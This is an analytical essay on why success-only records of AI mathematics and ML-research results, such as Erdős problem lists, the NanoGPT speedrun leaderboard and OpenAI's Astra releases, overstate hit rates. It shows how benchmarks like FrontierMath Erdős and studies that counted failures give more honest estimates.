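# Correcting for unreported failures when judging AI research ability from success records

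## Success records and the failures they leave out

Companies, journalists and researchers now regularly credit AI systems with research results, including proofs of long-open mathematical conjectures and faster ways to train language models. Most of the public evidence consists of success-only records, which are lists, announcements or leaderboards that leave out failed attempts. Such a record is good evidence that a system can produce a certain kind of result at least once. It doesn't show the system's hit rate, the share of attempts that succeed, because calculating that requires the total number of attempts, which developers seldom publish.

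On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented new results from an internal version of Astra, then its unreleased next model. The results ranged from sphere packing (how densely equal balls can fill a space) to group theory and the theory of computation. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. OpenAI called the ten "a selection" but did not say how many results or problems it had selected from. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, remarked in a blog entry of the same title that day that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without solving them.

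Willison read the figure of about $2,000 as the cost of each problem. OpenAI described it as the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers bill the use of a model). That wording suggests $2,000 for all ten problems, or about $200 each, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also gave the figure as a total. The price is notional because OpenAI calculated it at the rates for a different model, Sol. Willison's question applies on either reading, because the figure covers only the searches that ended in the published solutions.

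*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a post in which Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success. Brown added that OpenAI had not spent a lot on each problem and could have used much more computing power, but he did not say how many attempts had failed. Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, objected that OpenAI had reported how many problems it solved but not how many it tried.

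Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, a model already publicly available, and had solutions to five of them within 24 hours. Marcus wondered whether OpenAI's real advance had been finding out which open problems this sort of search could solve. Mowshowitz observed that people who try Fable or Sol on other unsolved problems also get results sometimes, but less often. Fable's success rate of five out of ten applies to problems that another model had already solved, so it can't be used as the rate for open problems in general.

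### Community lists and leaderboards

Volunteers keep a second kind of success-only record. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, which the website erdosproblems.com collects. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki that tracks what AI tools have contributed to them. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarised the wiki's warnings in January 2026. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Many of the easier ones never received serious study, so a problem's age is poor evidence that people tried and failed to solve it. More than once, an AI system "solved" a problem whose solution had already been published. Because people rarely report failures, Tao advised against inferring any success rate from the wiki.

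Tao also noticed that the solutions with the most AI involvement tended to be the simplest, which he attributed partly to selection. Autonomous systems are cheap to run on hundreds of problems at once, so their successes come largely from obscure questions with straightforward answers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, and Tom Adamczewski take a similar view in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems fixed in advance. Bloom considers many of the problems that AI has solved to be forgotten ones that needed only small changes to familiar techniques, though he makes exceptions for a few famous problems, two of which were among OpenAI's ten. Entries on the list of solved problems can therefore represent very different achievements. In January 2026 Tao estimated that one to two per cent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the tools of the time to solve with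 minimal human help. That was an expert's judgement about the whole collection, and nobody could have calculated it from the list of solved problems.

Leaderboards of records are the third kind. A well-documented example from machine-learning research is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight graphics processors. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the contest's history in April. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record is a version of the code that beat the previous best time, so the table leaves out ideas that made training slower and good ideas that fell just short of the record.

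Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea. It did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four cases are few and the recent human records looked much the same. Nobody outside the teams knows how closely people directed the agents, how much computing the agents used, or how many attempts failed first.

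Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how much a success record can leave out. It describes two weeks in which two coding agents worked on another track of the same contest, where the aim is to reach the target in the fewest training steps. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of processor time. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The company's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. In one session, the staff required every idea to be new, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline. That session would not have appeared on a leaderboard, and it is public only because Prime Intellect released its logs.

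### What Tao found undisclosed

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, writes the claim that AI can do mathematical research as a template with blanks: some tools, at some expense and under some human supervision, will accomplish some tasks with some rate of success. People who argue about "the" capability of AI have often filled in the blanks differently. Tao thinks most of the available evidence does little to settle the matter because nobody gathered it under controlled conditions. People announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used and the extent to which earlier literature already contained the answer. A few months earlier, Tao had described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta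 Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

Each omission makes a success harder to interpret. A proof found on the first try is stronger evidence of a system's ability than an identical proof found on the fiftieth. Humans can also help by choosing the problem, wording the prompt or giving a hint halfway through. OpenAI stated that its system had generated the mathematical arguments, but Willison still wanted to see the prompts, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that without them it is unclear how much human insight may have steered a search. In addition to the shortcomings Tao identified, they point out that developers do not systematically run different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to solve them.

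Overlap with earlier work caused the most trouble for OpenAI's ten results. OpenAI first wrote that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Within days, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University pointed out that a central argument in the sphere-packing proof had appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and other specialists traced the key step of the group-theory result to papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI withdrew the sentence about a decade without progress, as Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra's results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) recounts. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still admired the group-theory result. Thom had been trying since 2019 to make its strategy work, and Astra did so by combining the two earlier papers.

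Lean could not have settled the dispute, because a proof checker tests whether each step follows but can't test whether an idea is new. So the numerator can also be uncertain, because how many of the ten count as hits depends on the reader's standard of novelty.

### Terms from the study of publication bias

Medicine and psychology faced the same problem long before AI did, and their statisticians developed terms and corrections for it. The "file drawer" is their term for results that researchers obtained but never reported. If a job-seeker tells friends about every offer but no rejections, the friends cannot tell whether an offer followed five applications or two hundred. *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes the extreme case, in which no effect in a field is real. The usual statistical test will still give a false positive in about 5 per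 cent of studies. If journals publish only those studies, every published finding is false, and the other 95 per cent of studies remain in file drawers.

The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because every published result in Rosenthal's extreme case is false, whereas a proof that Lean has checked remains valid however many failures preceded it. In mathematics, unreported failures distort the reader's idea of how often the system succeeds.

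The reporting probability is the chance that an attempt with a given outcome becomes public. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 restaurant meals are bad, and that diners review half of the bad meals and a tenth of the others. The public sees 50 complaints among 140 reviews, so about 36 per cent of meals seem bad when the true share is 10 per cent. Someone who knew both reporting probabilities could recover the true counts by dividing the 50 complaints by one half and the 90 other reviews by one tenth. Clinical trials are also reported unevenly. A 2009 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assembles medical evidence, found that trials with positive findings are published more often and sooner than trials with negative ones, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Common Misteaks*, a guide to errors in statistics. In a success-only record, the reporting probability of a failure is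 zero, so the correction used for the restaurant reviews is impossible because it would mean dividing zero visible failures by zero.

Meta-analysis pools many studies of one question into a single estimate. If ten neighbours each time the same bus journey, their average is a better guide than any one timing. But if only the neighbours who had a quick ride write down their times, the average is too short, and collecting more times in the same way does not help. Statisticians call this publication bias when it arises from what researchers and journals choose to publish. To correct for it, they start from the reported results and an assumption about how results come to be reported.

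### Why the hit rate matters

The simplest reason to want the number of problems tried is that the average cost of a result depends on it. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared OpenAI's $2,000 to the price of a winning lottery ticket, which doesn't show how many tickets the player bought. The average cost of a result is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI spent $200 on every problem, its ten results would have cost $400 each if it tried 20 problems and $20,000 each if it tried 1,000. These figures may be too low, since a successful search can stop when it finds an answer, while a failed one may run until the budget is gone. They also exclude the human work of choosing problems and checking proofs.

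Forecasts of automated research have a related problem. If the number of announced results doubles in half a year, the systems may have become more capable and twice as likely to succeed, or their developers may have tried twice as many problems, perhaps only because they had a larger budget. Readers can't tell which happened from the announcements alone.

The question is most pressing for AI research, where companies hope that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors. Mowshowitz regards this as the main reason the August results matter, since successes in much of that work, as in mathematics, can be verified. For example, an engineer who makes a program faster can measure the gain. If checking costs little, a laboratory can tolerate a low hit rate and discard the failures. If each test needs a large training run, the same hit rate could make the agents uneconomic. METR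 (2026) proposed in July to compare agents and people by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human researchers become more cost-effective than agents. Its first rough estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun was that a further 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. To compare an agent with that figure, an analyst needs to know the total spent on the agent, including the cost of failed runs, which the leaderboard does not record.

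A few teams report all their attempts. The mathematicians who tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems, for instance, reported how it did on every one. Most announcements, lists and leaderboards don't include failures, so a reader who wants a success rate has to estimate it from the successes. Can statisticians' corrections for publication bias recover the share of AI research attempts that succeed from such records? Where they cannot, what would laboratories have to record for anyone to know it?

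## What counts as an attempt, a hit and a hit rate

Calculating a hit rate requires specifying the set of problems, the unit of attempt (a problem, a run or a dollar), the budget, and the standard a result must meet. Changing any one of these can give the same model a very different rate. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark illustrates this well because Adamczewski and Bloom published the failures along with the successes.

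### The benchmark and its scores

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, runs the benchmark. In August 2026 Bloom's website listed 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Bloom chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, and required that solving any of them would give a human a paper worthy of a high-level journal. The choice is openly subjective and leans towards Bloom's favourite topics. But Bloom made it before the scored runs, so nobody could drop a problem because a model had failed on it.

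The selection became 68 conjectures, each stated in Lean. A model may prove or disprove each one. Fifty came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed them. A model works alone, without internet access, but it has a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture. The attempt ends when a separate program, Comparator, accepts a proof of exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, or when the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

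Five models took the test. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, a score of 3 per cent. It disproved problem 74, on colouring infinite graphs, in 15 hours for $218, and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none.

Astra's score includes a correction for price. OpenAI had not yet published the model's price, so Epoch's software charged it at Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Runs that reached the metered limit of $300 had actually used between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every run and removed a third success, a disproof of problem 1, because it had cost $405. The failures needed no adjustment, since a run that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300.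 One distortion remains, because Astra could check its remaining budget, and the display still showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300. Astra might have worked differently if the display had been accurate.

### Several rates for one model

Epoch also ran Astra repeatedly on the same conjectures, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 at least once (problems 1, 74, 126, 548 and 571). Adamczewski and Bloom do not treat this result as a benchmark score, because the extra runs followed no fixed protocol.

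Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 runs on the five conjectures it resolved and failed in all 172 completed runs on 56 others. The remaining seven conjectures presumably had only their one benchmark run each, so the total is about 199 runs.

| Unit of attempt | Spending limit | Hits | Attempts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, tried once | $200 | 0 | 68 | 0% |
| Conjecture, tried once | $300 | 2 | 68 | 2.9% |
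| Conjecture, tried once | about $550 | 3 | 68 | 4.4% |
| Conjecture, tried one to six times | varied | 5 | 68 | 7.4% |
| Single run | varied | 14 | about 199 | 7.0% |

The $200 row is as it is because the two benchmark solutions each cost more than $200. That was partly luck, since in other runs Astra disproved problem 74 for as little as $47 and proved problem 126 for $154.

The last two rates are close only by coincidence. The 7.4 per cent is the share of conjectures that Astra resolved at least once. The 7.0 per cent is the share of runs that succeeded, and it depends on how Epoch divided its runs among the conjectures. The five resolved conjectures averaged four runs each, while the others averaged fewer than three. Weighting every conjecture equally gives an average success rate per run of 4.7 per cent. A hundred more successful runs on problem 74 would raise the per-run rate to 38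 per cent without resolving another conjecture.

The choice of problems matters even more. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used a similar set-up to test models on conjectures from the volunteer-edited On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 per cent of a random subset of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43 per cent. Both scored zero on the Erdős problems with $300. The encyclopedia's conjectures are also open, but most have probably received little attention. For 47 per cent of the full set of 492, the entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references. Astra's 3 per cent likewise contrasts with its record score on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks, reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee).

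On the encyclopedia's conjectures, Adamczewski found that the share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without the budget. Adamczewski estimated the increase from how much each successful run had spent when it succeeded, and a model told it had a smaller budget might have worked differently.

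### The cost of a resolution

A third unit is money. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two resolutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five conjectures, or over $44,000 per conjecture.

The $20,000 is about what 68 attempts would cost if each stopped at $300. Because of the pricing error, most ran to nearly twice that. At Astra's actual prices, the run must have used about $37,000 of computing. It produced three resolutions, including the one the correction removed, at about $12,000 each. If the $220,000 includes that sum, the further runs cost more than $180,000 and added only problems 548 and 571, along with nine more solutions to conjectures Astra had already resolved. The average cost per resolution rose because the first pass had resolved the easiest conjectures, and most of the later money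 was spent on the ones that remained.

Some published costs leave out failures. In the encyclopedia test, Adamczewski gives an average cost per resolved conjecture of $10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved 147 of the 492 with a limit of $50 each. No resolution by any model cost more than $47, so the average evidently covers only the successful runs. If each of Opus's 345 failures used its full $50, all its runs together cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolution. The $10 figure is useful for judging how long a successful search takes, but a buyer who doesn't know in advance which conjectures the model will resolve should expect to pay closer to $127 for each resolution.

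### Success in at least one of several tries

Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of solving a certain problem on every run, and that the runs are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

On problem 548, for example, Astra succeeded in one run out of three. If its true chance of success on each run was one third, three runs would give at least one success with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent.

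The formula is correct for a single problem, but it fails when applied to the average success rate for a whole collection. Suppose a model always solves ten of 100 problems and never solves the other 90. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, so the formula gives 65 problems solved after ten tries at each. The true number is still ten, because extra tries don't change the result on any of the problems.

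Astra's results are close to this extreme. If every run had the same 7.0 per cent chance of success and every conjecture got three runs, which is about the average here, Astra should have resolved 13 conjectures, but it resolved five. It disproved problem 74 in all six runs and proved problem 126 in all four, so these two account for ten of its 14 successful runs. It disproved problem 1 in two runs out of four, and proved problems 548 and 571 in one run out of three each.

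The benchmark rate of 2 in 68 gives a better total, about six conjectures after three tries, but the match is accidental. The later runs had larger budgets, and a uniform rate can't explain how the successes clustered. If every run had a 2 in 68 chance of success, six runs on a given problem would all succeed less than once in a billion times.

The remedy is to apply the formula to each problem separately and then average the results. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write the success rate in *k* tries on a collection of problems as 1 minus the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*. For two or more tries, this is lower than the rate calculated from the average *p*, unless all the problems are equally hard for the model.

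An older test had enough runs to show how large the error can get. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 hard mathematics problems with known answers. GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of them in one run and 46 per cent in at least one of the 32. If all the problems were equally hard, the formula would give more than 99.99 per cent instead of 46. The researcher then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, and it solved none of them.

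Astra's failures are weaker evidence, because it had at most five completed runs on any conjecture that it didn't resolve. A conjecture that it could solve one time in ten would remain unresolved after three runs with probability 73 per cent. So Astra may well have been able to solve some of the 63 unresolved conjectures, and statisticians can estimate how many from repeat counts like these. The formula also depends on *k*, the number of tries, which a laboratory leaves out when it announces only the best of many runs.

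Repeated runs can also make a rate look more certain than it is. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the problems. They set the models' output to be less random than is usual in such work, which may have increased the agreement. An analyst who treated one model's 495 runs as independent would get a margin of error about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, the margin would be about twice as wide as it should be, because the analyst would be treating lasting differences in difficulty as luck.

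Astra's 199 runs likewise cover only 68 conjectures. From these runs we can be fairly certain that the model can resolve problems 74 and 126 again, but much less certain how it would do on another list of similar difficulty. If the 68 were a random sample of such problems, which they were not, two successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 10 per cent for the model's true success rate. The other four models resolved none, and each of those results would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

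### Hard cases

Infrastructure failures stopped some of Epoch's extra runs before they produced a result, and Adamczewski and Bloom did not count those runs. Excluding a run is reasonable when the machine crashes for reasons unrelated to the problem, though it may still raise the hit rate a little, because unsuccessful runs last longer and so have more time to crash. But a run that a researcher abandons because it looks hopeless belongs in the denominator as a failure. Otherwise a laboratory could improve its hit rate by giving up early.

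How partial results are counted depends on how finely the problems are divided. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four. In one of the other three, it settled two of three parts, and in another, only a variant of the question. The hit rate for statements is 9 in 353, but dividing the four solved problems by 353 would mix problems with statements. FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of this ambiguity by using one question, chosen in advance, for each problem that has several versions. It gives no credit for progress short of a proof or disproof, even for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians would often value.

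A correct proof can also count as a failure because it costs too much to write in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about how often a distance can repeat among points in the plane. An OpenAI model's solution took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model that found such an argument during the benchmark would almost certainly run out of money before formalising it, and would score zero. The 3 per cent is therefore the rate at which models find a proof and formalise it within $300, which may be well below the rate at which they find one.

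Human referees can accept an ordinary proof, but their standard is harder to keep constant. First Proof tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. In its second round, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions from four systems, and at least one submission passed for seven of the ten problems. The referees also judged novelty and exposition, and they could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such judgements are subjective and that experts must repeat the work for every new system.

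Formal checking can wrongly count a hit when the Lean statement doesn't match the conjecture. One of the encyclopedia's conjectures concerns whether a sequence is a shifted copy of one in a figure in someone else's paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate. It counted as a resolution and cost $3. The choice of checker also affects the total slightly. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's results with Comparator instead of the original program, the total fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had a defect, and accepted two proofs on which the first checker had run out of resources.

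Whether a solution could be a rediscovery depends on when the problem was first solved. Some of the answers that Google DeepMind's Aletheia system gave to Erdős problems turned out to be in the literature already. Nobody had solved any of the 68 conjectures when Epoch AI fixed its list, so the first solutions could not be copies. By 29 October 2026, Epoch's benchmark page listed 17 of them as solved, many through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. That is a quarter of the list, but it isn't any model's hit rate, because it combines Epoch's runs with outside solutions for which there is no count of attempts. Models trained after those proofs appeared may reproduce them. Epoch can leave out the conjectures solved before a model's training data ends, but the remaining ones will probably be harder, so a fair comparison has to score older models on the same reduced list.

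A model can also produce the same argument in more than one run. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, its four proofs of problem 126 also contained three, and its two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. The 14 successful runs therefore contain about nine distinct arguments on five conjectures.

One idea may also settle several conjectures at once. The benchmark includes the question of how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be five, six or seven, and the list has a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is five would also disprove the other two, so one discovery would count as three hits. Counting problems instead of conjectures avoids this and reduces the list from 68 to 65. But the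 seven problems about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, would still count separately even if one idea solved them all. Bloom chose them so that solving one should not immediately solve another, and Adamczewski and Bloom would be surprised if a single new insight answered all seven, but they do not rule it out.

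## AI research programmes that counted their failures

Several groups have published how many problems their AI systems tried as well as how many they solved. Most of the mathematics groups worked on Erdős problems and solved between 1 and 3 per cent of those they tried. OpenAI's October 2026 release suggests a rate of about 9 per cent, on a much larger set of problems that the company described in less detail.

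### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

The most detailed count comes from Google DeepMind. In December 2025 its researchers spent eight days running Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the answers at each stage of checking.

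Aletheia's built-in verifier, which assesses proofs written in ordinary language, let through 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant topics, quickly narrowed these down to 27 for a smaller group of experts to study closely. The graders couldn't mark 12 of the 212 right or wrong, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

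| Standard | Answers | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 0.3% |

Misread questions disqualified more of the correct answers than any other problem. Sometimes the website or Erdős's own paper had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because the researchers had not given it the definitions that Bloom's site uses. On problem 75, it correctly answered a nontrivial question that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then explained that the question was not the intended one.

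Eight of the 13 remaining answers were already in the literature. In five cases Aletheia had found the published solution. In the other three it produced its own argument, and people later found an earlier one. The answer to problem 1089, for instance, is in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled an Erdős problem. Of the five answers that appeared to be new, three each addressed only one part of a multi-part problem. The other two were complete solutions, though the one to problem 652 follows immediately from published results.

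The team once counted nine new solutions. The count fell to five as they searched the literature and showed the work to outside experts, but not because any proof turned out to be wrong. If Google DeepMind had announced each solution as soon as someone confirmed the mathematics, the public could have heard of nine new results. Feng and colleagues treat even five as an upper limit, because they find it highly plausible that people discovered these answers years ago and thought them too minor to publish. Their experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

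Aletheia produced new solutions to five Erdős problems after eight days of computing, a hit rate of 0.7 per cent. An announcement that left out the hit rate would have been accurate, but it would probably have given readers a high opinion of the system. The rate measures the combined performance of the agent, its verifier and the human graders. It may slightly understate what Aletheia can find, because nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and some of them may have been correct.

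The results also took human work. The graders marked 200 answers to obtain 13 useful ones, or about 15 for each. The slowest step was checking whether an answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the right question. Feng and colleagues, who reported their failure figures prominently on Tao's advice, point out that claims about AI "accelerating" mathematics usually rest on cases where it saved time. Such claims seldom include the hours that people spend on wrong answers.

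### Formal statements and a log of attempts

George Tsoukalas and colleagues tested their agent on all 353 formal Erdős statements that volunteers had by then translated for Google DeepMind's public library. It resolved nine, or 2.5 per cent. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, so nobody had to check them by hand, but someone still had to decide what they proved.

Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven problems, numbers 26, 125, 152 and 846, as clean resolutions. On problem 26 the agent did more than the question required by disproving a weaker variant of the conjecture, which also ruled out the original. Problem 741 is harder to classify. It concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set, and mathematicians define density in more than one way. For one part, the agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved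 it under another. A third version is still open, although Bloom's website now lists the problem as solved.

A press release could fairly report the result of the same run as "nine statements", "seven problems" or "four problems". The 2.5 per cent figure also depends on which problems volunteers had chosen to translate into Lean. Nobody had picked them for their importance or difficulty, and problems that are easy to state in Lean may be easier or harder to solve than the rest.

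Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, it showed success rates of one to two per cent in January 2026, with most successes on the easier problems. Tao estimated that month that the same share of open Erdős problems was within reach of AI. The two figures may not be independent, since Tao was following the same attempts.

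The news that week was that Neel Somani had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem. But Feng and colleagues list 281 among the problems whose AI solutions people first announced as new and later found to be redundant with the literature, though Tao judged the model's proof to be "rather different" from the earlier ones. Whether the result counts as a success depends on whether a new proof is enough or the theorem itself has to be new. Readers who saw only this news would have had no reason to suspect that about 98 or 99 attempts in 100 were failing.

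### OpenAI's 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It sorted them into 372 groups, one per problem, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented the number attempted as part of an effort to be transparent. The company had not given this number for its ten results in August.

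Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3 per cent. The rounding in "about 4,000" makes little difference, because the rate would be 10.6 per cent if the true total were 3,500 and 8.3 per cent if it were 4,500. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18 per cent, but that would count many problems twice. More seriously, neither the 372 nor the 4,000 fits the definition of a hit rate.

The 372 include partial results. OpenAI counted results that resolve a problem or make substantial progress on it, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63 per cent of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27 per cent solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 5.9 per cent of the problems tried.

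A partial result can be worth more than most complete ones. The most celebrated paper in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have a real part of 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would instantly receive a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The paper would still count as a miss if a hit means resolving the stated problem, because it does not settle the Riemann hypothesis.

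Machine-checked proofs provide a stricter count. At first, about 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, or about 156 if that percentage refers to the 372 problems. Some of these proofs may establish only special cases, so Lean could have checked anywhere from 18 full solutions (because 234 and 156 add up to 18 more than 372) to 156. That gives a hit rate of between about 0.5 and 3.9 per cent. The rate was bound to rise because OpenAI was still adding Lean proofs. A result without one isn't necessarily wrong.

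Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. They saw little room for a mismatch in the zeta function result, because its statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition. The Aletheia study gives a reason to check the other results. Aletheia's share of technically correct answers was 9.0 per cent, almost the same as OpenAI's 9.3, but it fell to 1.9 per cent once experts had compared the answers with the intended questions. OpenAI used a later model, and nothing suggests that its figure will shrink by the same factor, but this comparison had barely begun for the 372.

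Withdrawals have had little effect on the rate so far. OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. If each had been the only paper on its problem, the rate would fall from 9.3 to 9.2 per cent. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

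The withdrawals show that the results depend on one another. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, which had been an open question for decades. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and four papers cite the zeta function result. A single mistake could therefore remove several hits, and a single good idea may have produced several. This makes the 372 results weaker evidence about the model's success rate than 372 independent results would be.

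#### Which problems, and how many tries?

A total of 4,000 doesn't show how OpenAI chose the problems or which ones the model failed on. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted them during testing, which suggests that staff assembled them to evaluate it. Staff could have favoured famous problems, or problems that looked solvable. The same model would have scored higher on 4,000 easier problems.

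OpenAI's success rate may have been higher on the problems that AI models consider important. Leech and colleagues found that the release covers 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. If each of the 90 corresponds to a different one of the 372 results, OpenAI's rate on the listed problems was at least 18 per cent, because it can't have tried more than 500 of them. The other 282 results came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most about 8 per cent.

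This is the opposite of the pattern in the Erdős data, where the successes tend to be on obscure questions. OpenAI may have spent more on the famous problems, or AI models may rank a problem highly when it has a large literature, which also gives a solver more to build on. Choosing between these explanations requires the list of failures.

The number of tries per problem is also uncertain. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt given to a single agent. That could be true even if OpenAI's staff prompted the model several times on a problem and one of those prompts worked. The company published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results.

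OpenAI's release also doesn't show how often the model succeeds at any fixed level of spending. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same on average, the whole exercise cost nearly eleven times as much per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Some attempts had much larger budgets. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours. OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations.

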